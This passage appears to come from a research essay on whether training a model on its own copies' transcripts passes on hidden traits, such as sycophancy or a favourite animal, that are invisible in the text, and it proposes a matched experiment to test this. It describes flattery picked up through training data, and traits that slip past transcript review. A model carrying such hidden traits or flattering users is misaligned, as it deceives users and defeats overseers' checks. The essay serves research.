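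In practice, copies of a model have different roles, tools and users. A copy that is pressured to flatter someone over a long conversation, or instructed to win a negotiation, writes text that reflects those conditions. If the developer removes the conditions from the data before training, the training will, on average, move the model toward behaving as if they were still present. Some of this effect will be visible in the text, but the experiments with numbers suggest that some of it may not be. Keeping the original instructions in the training input would prevent the effect in theory, but it would also prevent the model from benefiting from good conditions.

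The evidence doesn't show how strong this effect would be in a realistic mixture. The experiments used thousands of examples from a single biased source, while transcripts from many copies would contain many influences. Some of these would cancel out, though not necessarily evenly. When Zhao and Zhong gave a teacher two favourite colours with opposed internal directions, the preference for one rose and the preference for the other fell in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for colours with similar directions.

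Reading the transcripts is therefore a poor check. Testing the trained model is better if the tests are broad enough. A trait may show only under the system prompt used in training, or a related trait may appear instead. A trait may also be present before it shows in replies. In one of Feng's runs, the probability of answering "cat" rose steadily for a thousand training steps while the model almost never gave that answer.

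### An experiment that would settle it

A matched experiment would use one target model and one harmless behaviour that is easy to measure, such as naming the weakest point of its own answer. Copies of the target model, a model from a different family, and people would all answer the same questions with the same instruction to show this behaviour. A fourth set of answers could come from a model with the same architecture and training text as the target but different initial weights. Open model families such as Pythia include such variants at small sizes.

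The researchers would collect many answers per question from each group and keep those that are equally predictable to the target model when it doesn't see the instruction. The answers should match in both average perplexity and the spread of token probabilities. Independent judges would check that the answers are equally correct and show the behaviour equally clearly. Each group would also write a control set without the instruction, so that the researchers could subtract the effect of its general style.

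Each training set would need its own best learning rate, since a shared rate produced a false pattern in the work on LoRA. Each would also need to be tested at sizes from a few hundred to tens of thousands of examples. The experiment would compare the number of steps to a given rate of the behaviour, the highest rate reached, how far the behaviour spreads to other prompts, and the loss of other abilities. To test for hidden traits, the writers' instructions could also include a favourite animal that never appears in the text.

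If the sets worked equally well once matched for predictability, low perplexity would explain the advantage of a model's own text, and a developer could get the same benefit by choosing or rephrasing other people's answers. If training on the copies' text still produced the visible behaviour in fewer steps or to a higher level, shared weights would matter for ordinary training as well. Current results would also fit an outcome in which the copies' text has no special advantage for the visible behaviour but is much better at passing on the animal.
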